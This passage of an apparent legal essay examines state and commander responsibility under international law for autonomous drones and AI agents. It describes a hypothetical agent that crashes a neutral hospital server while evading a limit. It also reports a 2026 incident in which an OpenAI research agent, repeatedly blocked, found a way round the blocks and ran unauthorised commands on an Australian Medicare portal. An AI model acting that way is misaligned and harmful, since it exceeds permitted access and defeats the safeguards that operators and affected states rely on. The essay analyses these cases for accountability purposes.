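| Flawed drones sink two warships | The owner is in breach | No breach if the owner shows that its testing and safeguards were reasonable | Probably a breach, because thorough trials should have exposed the fault |
| Poisoned drones hit a cruise ship and a naval centre | The owner is in breach unless a defence such as force majeure applies | Probably a breach if the poisoning came before the owner's tests; perhaps none if it came later and security was reasonable | Probably a breach, unless security was very strong and a reasonable state would not have expected such skill |
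| Two drone fleets escalate | The state that sank the other's drones is in breach unless the warning shots were an armed attack | Probably a breach by both, since each should have foreseen the encounter | A breach by both, more clearly |

In the poisoning case, the rival that sabotaged the drones may also be responsible. If it could foresee that the drones might fire missiles at somebody, there is a good argument that it caused an unlawful use of force. If it could not, it has probably only interfered unlawfully in the affairs of the drones' owner. The third state may be tempted to strike back at the owner. Deeks advises the owner to contact that state immediately and perhaps share technical evidence of the poisoning, because a state that believes the explanation has no need to use force in self-defence.

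In the escalation case, much depends on the rules each state gave its drones. The United States does not regard warning shots as a use of force, but it may be unreasonable to fire them in response to jamming, which threatens little, or without trying gentler warnings first. It is also unclear whether a sailor's right of self-defense extends to a drone when no human life is at risk. Deeks thinks such an encounter might have counted as a freak event in 2015, but that states should now expect their drones to meet, since many underwater drones are in service.

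The higher standard gives nearly the same results as the strict one, partly because of how it treats evidence. Deeks infers from the sinking of the warships that proper trials would have prevented it. If courts regularly reasoned this way, almost every serious failure would count as proof of inadequate testing, and a state could rarely show that it had been careful enough. That result would suit supporters of strict responsibility, but not a government that agreed to "reasonable care" in the hope of a real defence.

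### What care requires before launch

Reasonable care with an ordinary rifle depends mostly on how the soldier uses it, but most of the care for an autonomous system has to come before it is used, because nobody will be present to correct its errors. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is the main legal check. As Gaeta sets out, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review, and the Protocol does not say how accurate a weapon must be to pass.

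Neil Davison, a former adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues that reviewers should demand a very high level of confidence for autonomous weapons, because a commander must judge whether an attack is lawful earlier and with less information than with other weapons. But Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, finds that states neither agree on nor clearly understand how much error they should tolerate. Bo asks whether a weapon would be indiscriminate by nature if it were wrong half the time, or only if it were wrong 70 per cent of the time.

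Testing has to cover both the targets a system should attack and the people and objects it should leave alone. Bo reports that testing for the second is often harder, and that many states acknowledge the difficulty of training a system to recognise people who are wounded, surrendering or no longer taking part in the fighting. Test results may not carry over to new conditions, so a general reliability figure is of limited use. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* recommends asking instead whether a system is reliable for a particular task and user.

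Precautions at the time of the attack have to make up for what testing leaves uncertain. The commander can set a perimeter, keep a way to switch the drones off, and decline to launch if conditions differ from those of the tests. Security also matters at every stage. Deeks would probably hold a state responsible for firing a system that an enemy had poisoned before the legal review, because reasonable safeguards should have kept the enemy out and reasonable tests should have revealed the damage.

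These measures can fail together even when each office has done its own part. Bo argues that machine and human errors are usually linked, and quotes Hathaway and Khan on an ordinary targeting process in which everyone can blame a mistake on someone else's work. The analyst feels that the commander forced an unrealistically low casualty estimate, while the commander trusted the intelligence. Programmers, data labellers and testers can do the same. This should not matter for state responsibility, since all of them act for the state and a court can judge the state's care as a whole.

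Passing a test is therefore not enough to show that State A was careful in the bus case. State B can ask whether the tests included civilian vehicles with equipment on the roof, and why the drone did not shut down when it left its area. If a drone can still attack after losing track of its position, reasonable engineers should have considered the risk that it would attack across the border.

### Fifty wrong attacks in five thousand

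Suppose that State A's tests were good and found that 99 per cent of the drones' attacks hit a lawful target. Over a long campaign State A launches 5,000 of them, each makes one attack, and 50 of the attacks are wrong.

Under a strict reading, State A has committed 50 breaches. Under the reasonable-care standard, a court that considers the attacks one at a time may find none. Before each launch, State A could be 99 per cent confident that the attack would be lawful, and few people would call an officer careless for acting on that.

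But State A made no mistake of fact about the 5,000 attacks as a whole. If the errors are independent, the chance of fewer than 30 wrong attacks is below 1 per cent, so State A knew when it approved the campaign that dozens would almost certainly go wrong. A mistake of fact is a false belief, and State A's belief about its fleet was true. A court should therefore examine the decision to deploy the fleet under those conditions. If that decision was unreasonable, all 50 wrong attacks result from it.

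One objection is that every army knows some of its shells will fall short, and nobody treats using artillery as a breach for that reason. Pacholska notes that lawyers have traditionally not regarded harm from a technical error as a violation, but warns against labelling every failure of military AI a technical error. The comparison with artillery is weak because a stray shell misses what its crew aimed at, whereas a drone that destroys a bus may have worked without a fault and hit exactly what it selected.

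Three further facts would help a court decide whether the deployment was reasonable:

- *What the percentage measures.* Suppose instead that 99 per cent is the rate at which the software classifies vehicles correctly. The drones scan 100,000 vehicles, of which 1,000 are radar vehicles. They correctly attack 990 of these, but they also misclassify 1 per cent of the other 99,000, which is another 990. Half of all their attacks are then wrong. An army that reported "99 per cent accuracy" to its reviewers without stating which figure it meant would have been careless.
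- *What the errors have in common.* Fifty unrelated errors are hard to prevent. If 40 of them were buses with air conditioning on the roof, State A could have found the cause after the first few, and the duty that Hathaway and Khan describe would apply to the rest.
- *What the alternative was.* If human pilots would have been wrong in 2 per cent of the same attacks, the drones halved the number of errors.

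The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller relies on the last kind of comparison to defend autonomous weapons. Bo replies that militaries have not published the human error rates it requires, and that an army cannot cleanly separate human from machine error because machines rarely replace people entirely. The comparison also leaves out the number of attacks. Drones are cheap and do not risk a pilot's life, so an army that has them may attack more often. If State A would have sent pilots on only 1,000 of these missions, a 2 per cent error rate would have produced 20 wrong attacks instead of 50.

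The strict reading has a practical advantage here. It makes State A responsible for every additional wrong attack, which gives it a reason to launch less often as well as to test more carefully. If the rule requires only reasonable care, a state that has met the standard can launch far more often without becoming responsible for the wrong attacks that result. A court could prevent this by also asking whether so many launches were reasonable, but few courts are equipped to judge the scale of a military campaign.

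### Force majeure

A state that has breached a rule can still avoid responsibility if one of the defences in the ILC Articles applies. Force majeure, in Article 23, is the defence most likely to come up after a machine fails. The state must show that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, made it materially impossible to perform its obligation. It loses the defence if its own conduct caused the situation, alone or in combination with other factors, or if it had assumed the risk.

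International tribunals and the ILC have accepted the defence in some cases that involved weapons or war. The ILC's examples include a military aircraft in distress that accidentally releases its bombs, provided neglect did not cause the distress. An arbitral tribunal accepted it when enemy action destroyed lighthouses that Greece had requisitioned from their French owners. But France had to pay in 1906 after a warship at gunnery practice killed an American on a passing ship, because French neglect had caused the accident.

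Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Application of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, concludes that a state should never succeed with a force majeure defence for an autonomous weapon. Albader argues that malfunctions are foreseeable, since states have debated them for years and a semi-autonomous gun in South Africa killed several soldiers in 2007. The weapon was also not beyond the state's control, because the state chose to deploy it. A hacked weapon comes closer to meeting the conditions, as no system is completely secure and the state may be unable to regain control. But Albader argues that a state that deploys such a weapon knowing this has assumed the risk of interference.

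Albader's argument goes too far in one respect. If general knowledge that machines can fail makes every failure foreseeable, the ILC's example of the accidentally released bombs makes no sense, since everybody knows aircraft can get into distress. The ILC's commentary also describes a state as assuming a risk expressly, by agreement or by clear implication, and it is debatable whether launching a weapon implies this. Pacholska makes a better distinction between a mechanical malfunction, which lawyers usually treat as force majeure, and a design failure, for which a state may be responsible under Article 36. Most errors in target recognition are design failures, because the software is applying what it learned in training. When such an error is foreseeable, the state could have reduced the risk through better training, tighter limits or a decision not to launch.

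The defence matters mainly if responsibility is strict, because it may then be the only way for a careful state to avoid responsibility. If the rule requires only reasonable care, a careful state has committed no breach and does not need the defence, while a careless state cannot use it because its own neglect contributed to the accident. To use the defence for the bus, State A would have to prove that something it could neither foresee nor resist made the drone misread its data, which it cannot do while the cause is unknown.

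## When the system belongs to a company or a proxy

The attack on the bus was State A's act because its army launched the drone. That reasoning does not apply when someone else runs the system. A government may give loitering drones to an armed group, let a company sell them abroad, or tolerate hackers whose programs spread by themselves. Companies also run AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps without waiting for instructions. Many of these agents are dual-use. For example, an agent that can find a flaw in a website for a security test can also find one for a break-in.

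A state is not legally responsible for what people or firms do merely because they live or trade on its territory. The victim state can try to show that the private conduct legally counts as the first state's own, which the ILC Articles allow in a few situations. Otherwise it has to claim that the first state breached its own duty by doing too little to prevent the harm.

### The control test

Under Article 8 of the ILC Articles, the conduct of a person or group is a state's act if they are in fact acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice decided how much control is needed in Nicaragua v. United States (1986), which concerned the contras, a rebel force fighting the Nicaraguan government. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras and helped choose their targets. The Court held that this support did not make the contras'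 violations of the law of armed conflict acts of the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations happened.

The United States still lost much of the case. The Court held it responsible for mining Nicaraguan harbours, because people it paid had laid the mines on its agents' instructions. The Court also held it responsible for arming and training the contras, which it treated as unlawful in itself.

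In the 1999 *Tadić* case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test, under which a state is responsible for what an organised armed group does if it has "overall control" of the group. Equipping the group and helping to plan its military activity is enough. The International Court of Justice rejected this test for state responsibility in its 2007 *Bosnian Genocide* judgment, saying that it stretched the link between a state and the conduct "almost to breaking point". The Court therefore did not treat the massacre at Srebrenica as Serbia's act, although Serbia had given the Bosnian Serb army money and weapons.

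Suppose State A gives its drones to an armed group fighting State C, and one that the group launches crosses into State B and destroys the bus. Under the effective control test, the attack is State A's act if its officers ordered that mission or supervised the launch, but not if State A only supplied the drones and trained the crews.

Autonomy complicates the test because a state that supplies loitering drones, unlike one that supplies rifles, may still influence whom the group attacks. It may have written the target profile, and may still be able to update the software or disable the drones remotely. Its engineers may have done more to bring about the attack on the bus than the fighter who launched the drone. State B could argue that this amounts to control, but the Court asks about control of the particular operation, and a general target profile written months earlier looks more like equipment.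 State B would have a better case if State A had set the perimeter for that mission or had to approve each launch.

Responsibility is simpler to assign when one government sells drones to another. If the buyer's army launches them, the attack is the buyer's act. Under Article 16, the seller shares responsibility only if it helped the buyer commit a wrongful act and knew the circumstances of that act. A seller that never expected the drone to mistake a bus for a radar vehicle lacked that knowledge.

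### An agent that departs from its instructions

Under the ILC's commentary on Article 8, a state that gives a proxy lawful instructions does not normally assume the risk that the proxy will carry them out unlawfully. But if the state had effective control of the operation, the conduct is still attributed to it even when the proxy ignored a particular instruction. Attribution can also depend on whether the unlawful conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it.

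These rules are hard to apply to AI agents. Suppose an intelligence service hires a company to map an enemy's computer network and forbids it to touch neutral systems. When the company's agent finds its route blocked, it goes through a neutral hospital's server instead and crashes the server. The service did not instruct anyone to do this. It probably did not control the act either, since even the company's staff may have learned of it only days later, from the logs.

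It is debatable whether the intrusion was incidental to the mission, because the agent was still mapping the network but used a forbidden method. With a human contractor, a court can look for a private motive. A guard who robs a prisoner, for example, is no longer doing the state's work. An agent usually breaks a limit while pursuing the goal its operator set, which is a good reason to treat most departures as incidental. But a state can reply that it gave careful instructions and that the commentary does not make it responsible for everything its contractors do.

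The hospital's state cannot rely on Article 7, on exceeding instructions, because that article does not cover people connected to a state only through Article 8. It would apply if soldiers had run the agent, or if a statute had given the company governmental authority, for example to disable foreign servers in the state's defence. The legal result can therefore depend on who employs the operator, even when the software and the fault are the same. A government that supervises its contractors loosely is also harder to hold responsible under Article 8 than one that supervises them closely, which is one attraction of using proxies.

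### Adopting the conduct afterwards

A state can also become responsible for private conduct after the event. Under Article 11, the conduct counts as the state's act if, and to the extent that, the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own. The leading example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The International Court of Justice did not attribute the initial attack by militants to Iran, although Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy. Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue until the United States met certain demands. The Court held that this decision turned the continuing occupation into an act of the Iranian state.

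Under Article 11, a state does not adopt conduct merely by approving of it, so a minister who praises a group's drone strike has not adopted it. Governments have even less reason to adopt an accident. A more likely case is that a private AI agent breaks into a foreign ministry's network by mistake and its home state's intelligence service then uses the access. The service probably does not adopt the break-in by reading the stolen files. But if it keeps using the access, its own officers are intruding, and that is the state's act under Article 4 whether or not the state adopted the break-in.

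### The duty to prevent harm

If State B cannot attribute the private conduct to another state, it can still rely on that state's duty of due diligence. The other state is then responsible for its own failure to act, so State B does not have to prove that the other state controlled the private actor.

The best-known source of the duty is the *Corfu Channel* case, which also concerned weapons that went off without anyone choosing the target. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it found Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The Court held, as a general principle, that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. It ordered Albania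 to pay Britain about £844,000.

In *Handle with Care*, the international lawyers Coco and Dias (2024) apply this principle to AI. They think what states have to do matters more than the long argument over whether due diligence is a rule, a principle or a standard. They treat it as a flexible standard of conduct found in a varied set of separate duties, including the duties to prevent genocide and marine pollution. In *Corfu Channel*, the duty depends on what the state knew, what it was able to do, and whether it took reasonable measures.

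Responsibility here requires that the state knew, or ought to have known, about the harmful act. In Corfu Channel, the International Court of Justice would not presume that Albania knew about the mines merely because they were in its waters. It inferred knowledge from other evidence, including Albania's close watch on the channel and the view from its lookout posts.

Coco and Dias argue that the knowledge element is easier to prove for AI, because it is well documented that AI systems can fail in situations they were not trained for. If State A lets its companies use face-recognition software on ethnic groups in State B that the software was not trained to recognise, State A should have known that the software might violate their rights. The argument works well in this example because the mismatch is specific and a regulator could check for it. If it meant that every government should foresee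 every failure of every AI system, the knowledge element would always be met. Albader's argument that no malfunction is unforeseeable has the same weakness.

The principle requires a state to act reasonably according to its own capacity, but also to acquire the minimum government machinery that the task needs. During the American Civil War, a private shipyard on the Mersey built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy, and the ship destroyed Union merchant vessels. Britain, which was neutral, argued that its domestic law had given it limited power to intervene. In 1872 arbitrators rejected this excuse, holding that a state cannot justify a lack of diligence by the weakness of its own laws, and Britain paid $15.5 million. On this reasoning, a government could not defend itself by pointing out that it had no law on AI agents.

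The third element is reasonable measures, and what counts as reasonable depends on the risk. A related duty, the no-harm principle, requires states to prevent significant harm to other states from activities on their territory, as far as is feasible. Unlike the duty in *Corfu Channel*, it can apply even if the activity is lawful and the state knows only of a risk. The ILC's 2001 articles on preventing harm across borders, which are separate from the ILC Articles on responsibility, cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm. Greater potential harm calls for greater care, and states have to keep up with scientific and technological change. Coco and Dias conclude that for autonomous weapons, or for AI that controls power systems in nuclear plants, even the slightest chance of a malfunction calls for the utmost care.

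It is less certain that the no-harm principle covers damage to data. The ILC confined its articles on prevention to physical effects. Coco and Dias reply that the principle predates environmental law and that governments have applied it to some non-physical harm, such as the cost of evacuating people from danger. A drone that crosses a border and explodes falls within the ILC's articles much more clearly than an agent that copies files.

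The International Court of Justice gave its fullest recent treatment of due diligence in a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It held that customary law requires all states to use all the means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate system. The Court called this standard stringent because the threat is so serious. It said compliance depends on the available science, agreed international rules and standards, the state's capabilities, precaution, and whether the state assessed the risk and consulted those affected. The Court also said a state can be responsible for failing to regulate the emissions of companies under its jurisdiction, even though the emissions themselves are not its acts.

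That last point would apply naturally to AI developers. However, the opinion is not binding, and it concerns environmental harm. The Court could also rely on decades of treaties and an international scientific panel to work out what states should do, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

### Common Article 1 and the life of a system

The law of war imposes a more specific duty. Common Article 1 of the four 1949 Geneva Conventions commits states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions in all circumstances. Under the duty to respect, a state's own forces and those who act for it must comply. The duty to ensure respect also covers private people under the state's authority, whose compliance the state must try to secure. It must make this effort in peacetime too, which matters because companies design most military software long before a war begins.

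Marco Roscini, in *Military AI and Common Article 1*, works out what the duty means over the life of an AI system, from design to use and transfer. In brief:

- While companies are designing a system, the state should make them assess its compliance with the law of armed conflict, bring lawyers and engineers together early, and correct foreseeable problems with training data, bias and cyber security.
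- When the state buys a system, the contract should require evidence of testing and legal review, and monitoring after delivery.
- When soldiers use it, they need training on the particular function and enough information from the developer to know when its output is unreliable.
- When software updates, retraining or a new environment change how it performs, the state has to test and review it again.
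- Before a company exports it, the state has to assess whether there is a foreseeable risk that the buyer will use it to violate the law.
- If an incident occurs, the state needs a procedure to investigate it and laws that make clear who is liable.

Attack programs need additional safeguards because those that copy themselves can spread into civilian networks. Developers can build in limits, as they did with Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in about 2009. It manipulated equipment only where it found a particular piece of Siemens industrial software, and it had a self-destruct mechanism. A state that lets companies or volunteer hackers release self-spreading programs without comparable limits would find it hard to claim that it had made a reasonable effort.

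Common Article 1 would continue to bind State A after it delivered the drones to its proxy. If the group's drones keep hitting civilian vehicles, State A should correct the software, attach conditions to further deliveries or stop the deliveries. The *Nicaragua* judgment provides some support for this. The Court did not attribute the contras' violations to the United States, but it found that the United States had encouraged violations by giving the contras a manual on guerrilla warfare. It based the duty not to encourage violations on Common Article 1 and the general principles behind it.

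How far the duty extends abroad is disputed. Roscini writes that the International Committee of the Red Cross, several states, the UN Security Council and the International Court of Justice have interpreted it as requiring states to use their influence on warring parties anywhere, while others reject this reading. On the narrow reading, State A would still have to avoid encouraging the group's violations, but might not have to try to prevent them.

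Coco and Dias go furthest, suggesting that ensuring respect might require states to interpret the law so that it leaves no gap in accountability, with responsibility for negligence or even strict liability for machine error. Such a requirement is hard to derive from Common Article 1, because a duty to make reasonable efforts does not imply that somebody must be liable when those efforts fail.

### Objections to due diligence as a backstop

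Some governments deny that a general duty of due diligence binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts involving information technology, but listed this among voluntary norms. The United Kingdom has argued that states would hardly have called it voluntary if customary law already required it. Israel and New Zealand have expressed similar doubts. The United States said in 2021, in a UN collection of national positions, that it had not identified the state practice and sense of legal obligation needed to establish such a duty. Finland, France and the Netherlands describe due diligence as an obligation.

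Coco and Dias answer that international rules are technology-neutral, so a state does not need a special cyber rule to be bound by *Corfu Channel*. This argument works well against governments that accept the general principle and only want proof that it covers computers, but less well against the United States, which doubts the general obligation itself. The US position matters because American companies build many of the most capable agents. The dispute matters less for drones, because a state that knowingly let an armed group launch them at a neighbour from its territory could not avoid *Corfu Channel* by citing uncertainty about cyberspace.

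Another objection is that nobody knows what "reasonable" requires. Roscini's measures identify what a state should attend to, but not how many tests are enough or how risky a buyer must be before the state refuses an export licence. The rule is vague because it has to work for both a rich country that is home to the leading AI companies and a poor one that hosts a single data centre. To judge what is reasonable, courts can look at what similar states do, what companies promise in their safety policies, and what the state's regulators had recommended. These comparisons make clear neglect easy to identify, but leave a wide range of half-hearted regulation that a court could not confidently call a breach.

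Proof is a more serious difficulty. The evidence of what went wrong is usually in a company's logs, and the victim state must also show what another government knew. The test includes what a government "ought to have known" so that it cannot protect itself by not asking its companies about accidents, but states can still dispute how closely a government should have been watching.

Even a state that proves its claim may receive no compensation. In *Bosnian Genocide* the Court found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, since it had influence over the killers, knew of the serious risk and did nothing. But the Court ordered no compensation for that breach, because Bosnia had not shown with enough certainty that the killings would have been averted if Serbia had tried. Claims over autonomous systems face the same problem. If State B proves that State A should have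 required another round of tests, State A can reply that those tests might well have missed the fault.

### The Medicare portal, June 2026

One recent incident shows how these rules work when a company's AI agent enters a foreign government's computers. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicines. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in his *Press conference* (2026) that the agent was repeatedly blocked and found a way round the blocks. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), it gained unauthorised access to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

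Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had first tried to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. At the Medicare portal, it found that it could run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything.

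OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August while reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company told Australia on 10 September by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

Australia directed its complaint at the company. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the delay and the manner of the notification were unacceptable. Albanese set up an inquiry that would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Deputy prime minister Richard Marles compared the data to something behind a low fence that the agent had climbed, and stressed that nobody had asked it to. OpenAI said its models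 "took actions we did not intend" and later apologised.

In November the government accepted all the inquiry's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator, with financial penalties for companies that break its standards. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether the intrusion had broken any Australian law. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) mentioned closer scrutiny of Australia's technology relations with the United States. But neither ABC News report mentioned a claim that the United States was responsible, or any response from the American government.

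Such a claim would have been weak. OpenAI is not an American state organ, and the task came from its own research team. Albanese assumed that the purpose was commercial. Nothing in these accounts suggests that American officials gave instructions or had effective control, so Article 8 does not apply. Article 11 would require the United States to have adopted the intrusion as its own.

A due diligence claim would fit the facts better, since the United States has the power to regulate OpenAI. Australia would have to show that American officials knew, or ought to have known, that agents in company research were getting into foreign systems. OpenAI's knowledge from August does not count as the government's. The harm was also slight, because the portal held aggregate statistics that Australia has since published, and it probably falls below the threshold for the no-harm principle. *Corfu Channel*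 has no such threshold, but it requires an act contrary to Australia's rights, and states disagree about whether a minor intrusion into a government server violates sovereignty. The United States also does not accept that a general duty of due diligence exists.

The damage was so small that Australia's decision to pursue the company is poor evidence of what a government would do if an agent shut down a hospital network. It does show why domestic law is attractive, since Australia can fine a company that wants to do business there without having to prove what another government knew.

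This incident has had so much publicity that the agent's home state would find it harder to call the next one unforeseeable. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the inquiry recommended that Australia consider making companies report AI safety incidents within a fixed time, and look at options for a "failure to prevent" offence. A reporting law in Australia would alert Australian officials to such an intrusion sooner, and a similar law in the United States would alert American officials, who could then no longer say they did not know.

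## The view that commanders can be held criminally responsible

Even if State A compensates the families of the bus passengers, there may be no trial for the deaths, because the commander neither wanted nor expected to hit a bus. Some lawyers therefore turn to command responsibility, the doctrine that superiors can be held criminally responsible for failing to stop or punish their subordinates' crimes. A military commander can be guilty under this doctrine without wanting the crime or even knowing of it. But courts developed it for officers whose soldiers commit crimes, and lawyers disagree about whether a drone can take the soldier's place.

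### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces the modern doctrine of command responsibility to the 1945 trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded the Japanese forces in the Philippines. His troops had killed tens of thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila. An American military commission convicted him of failing to control those troops, and the Americans hanged him in February 1946. The prosecution produced no order from Yamashita to commit the killings, and his lawyers argued that the American advance had cut him off from the units responsible. Critics still say the commission punished him for his rank. A commander whose drones fly beyond radio range could likewise claim to have been cut off from them.

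In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg, trying senior German generals, required proof of personal neglect by the commander. Additional Protocol I put the doctrine into a treaty in 1977. Under Article 87, commanders must prevent breaches by members of their forces "and other persons under their control", and suppress and report them where necessary. Under Article 86, superiors do not escape responsibility if they had information from which they should have known of a subordinate's breach and did not do what they feasibly could. The UN tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda applied similar rules in the 1990s. The most important version today is Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

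### The elements of Article 28

The court worked out many of the details in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003.

A prosecutor must first show that the accused was the superior of the people who committed the crimes. Formal rank helps prove this, but a warlord without rank also qualifies if the fighters actually obey.

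The superior must also have had effective control over the subordinates, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish their crimes. This test differs from the *Nicaragua* test of the same name. The trial judges in *Bemba* looked for evidence of control such as the power to give orders and have them obeyed, to discipline or replace fighters, and to withdraw them from the field. Disobedience and a broken chain of command suggest that the superior lacked effective control.

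Article 28 covers military commanders who knew of the crimes or "should have known". The UN tribunals had required "reason to know", meaning that some information had put the commander on notice. In an early ruling on Bemba, judges at the International Criminal Court read Article 28 as stricter, holding that commanders have an active duty to find out what their troops are doing. On that reading, commanders who arrange never to receive reports can still be guilty.

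Finally, the commander must have failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" to prevent or repress the crimes or to submit them to the authorities for investigation. Neglecting any one of these duties can be enough. Article 28 also requires the crimes to have happened "as a result of" the commander's failure to exercise proper control. Judges disagree about what this means, since a failure to punish a crime cannot have caused it.

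A commander convicted under Article 28 of the Rome Statute is guilty of the subordinates' crime, such as murder. *New court, same division* (O'Sullivan, 2022) explains that this troubles many lawyers because a commander who only supervised carelessly can be convicted of a crime that normally requires intent. Some scholars and a few judges therefore describe command responsibility as a separate offence of neglecting a duty. O'Sullivan favours creating such an offence, but concludes that the Statute as written makes the commander responsible for the underlying crime.

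### What the Bemba appeal changed

In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Bemba and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. In June 2018 the Appeals Chamber acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority held that some of the acts fell outside the charges and that the trial judges had misjudged the measures he took.

The judgment made it harder to show that a commander did too little. Commanders may weigh the costs and benefits of different measures, including the effect on military operations, and do not have to take "every single conceivable measure". According to a passage reproduced in Global Military Justice Reform's *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018), commanders must not interfere with an independent inquiry they set up, so a court cannot fault them merely because the inquiry was poorly carried out. Prosecutors must also tell accused commanders which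 measures they allegedly should have taken. The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of a "remote commander" with troops abroad.

Diane Marie Amann, in *In Bemba, Command Responsibility Doctrine Ordered to Stand Down*, objects that the Bemba judgment goes far to excuse commanders who stay away from the field. Miles Jackson, a law professor at Oxford, argued in the same online debate that the judgment set no new rule on remoteness. Jackson's reading seems right as a matter of law, because distance matters only if it limits what a commander can do. Bemba's distance from his troops made it harder for him to investigate them, but a drone commander 1,000 kilometres from the front may be able to ground every drone with one message and read their flight records the same day.

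The appeal judges left the knowledge element unsettled. Two of the three in the majority wrote that "should have known" covers a commander who has an "awareness that something is going on" but lacks clear details. The third, Chile Eboe-Osuji, required a wilful failure that amounted to connivance. A commander who reads a report that a drone has destroyed a bus would meet the two judges' test for later attacks, but would probably not meet Eboe-Osuji's if the commander then made some honest effort to correct the fault.

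### The case for treating the machine as a subordinate

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) makes the fullest argument for extending command responsibility to autonomous cyber weapons. It begins with the similarities between commanding soldiers and controlling a program. Soldiers make their own decisions, but within limits set by an organised system of command. A commander can also limit what a program attacks, where and for how long, and can monitor, correct or withdraw it, using technical means instead of the training and discipline used with soldiers.

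On this account, a commander still has control over a program that attacks the wrong network, because the program has carried out the order. It has only processed the information differently than the commander expected. The commander would lack control if the program pursued a goal of its own outside the mission. Control would also be doubtful if nobody could communicate with the program, as with Stuxnet at Natanz, where the plant's computers had no connection to the internet.

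The proposal's practical value lies mostly in its knowledge element. Buchan and Tsagourias say that commanders cannot use a lack of technical expertise as an excuse and must scrutinise what a system reports to them. A commander should know that crimes are likely if a program mistook a civilian network for a military one in training, or if a technical report, a security company or the press has revealed a defect. Commanders who do not install available updates may also be liable. They do not have to predict everything a system will do, but a reasonable commander would not deploy one where its behaviour cannot be reliably predicted.

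Once a defect appears, the commander must have it patched or take the weapon out of use until it is safe. If the weapon is inside a closed network and nobody can stop it, the commander may have to warn the enemy. Buchan and Tsagourias would extend these duties to an officer who takes over command after the first attack, but international courts have so far refused to hold successors responsible for crimes committed before they took command.

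This view must also explain how a machine can commit a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a system might have the required knowledge, because it can detect circumstances and predict the results of an attack. But they prefer to argue that the prohibited act is enough, even without a guilty mind. They compare this with a mentally impaired soldier who kills civilians. The soldier is not to blame, but the killing is still wrongful, and a commander who could have prevented it is still responsible.

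Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, apply a similar idea to software that recommends targets. Their main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that scored Palestinians in Gaza on how closely they resembled militants and reportedly had an error rate of up to 10 per cent. They want courts to treat such systems as "digital subordinates". The commander's duty to train would become a duty to have the system properly designed, tested and updated, and the duty to intervene would become a duty to monitor it and stop it when necessary. Since disciplining software makes no sense, the people responsible for it would be disciplined instead.

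Some who hold this view prefer a negligence standard to strict liability, because the Rome Statute requires a guilty state of mind and judges have resisted convicting people of grave crimes without one. A negligence standard would still give commanders a reason to learn how their systems fail. Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, also argue that the theory of command responsibility will have to change as armies adopt autonomous systems.

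Scharf and Bazzy's version has two weaknesses that Buchan and Tsagourias mostly avoid. First, they say that target-recommending software is "not making decisions autonomously". If so, the officers who approve its recommendations are already human subordinates, and treating the software as a digital subordinate adds little. Second, they describe developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders because each influences what the system does, but even strong influence is not effective control. Buchan and Tsagourias would count a programmer outside the chain of command as a commander only in exceptional cases, and they exclude manufacturers and the officials who authorise weapons.

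### Spadaro's objections

Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that the extension fails on every element that involves the machine.

Her first objection is that control over a weapon differs from control over people. An army can also withdraw, replace or restrict a rifle, but that does not make the rifle a subordinate. Many of the signs of effective control that the judges listed, such as the power to promote and discipline, make sense only for people. Officers can delegate authority to soldiers because soldiers can be responsible for how they use it.

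Buchan and Tsagourias could reply that an autonomous drone, like a soldier but unlike a rifle, chooses its target. That is a good reason to impose a duty of supervision, but it does not change the wording of the law. Article 87 of the Protocol refers to members of the armed forces and other "persons", and lawyers understand "forces" in Article 28 to mean organised armed forces and units. Article 22 of the Rome Statute also forbids courts to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. Lawyers can argue about whether this applies directly to command responsibility, but a court that respected the principle would be reluctant to convict someone because a drone resembles a soldier. The objection therefore holds under present law, although a new treaty could overcome it.

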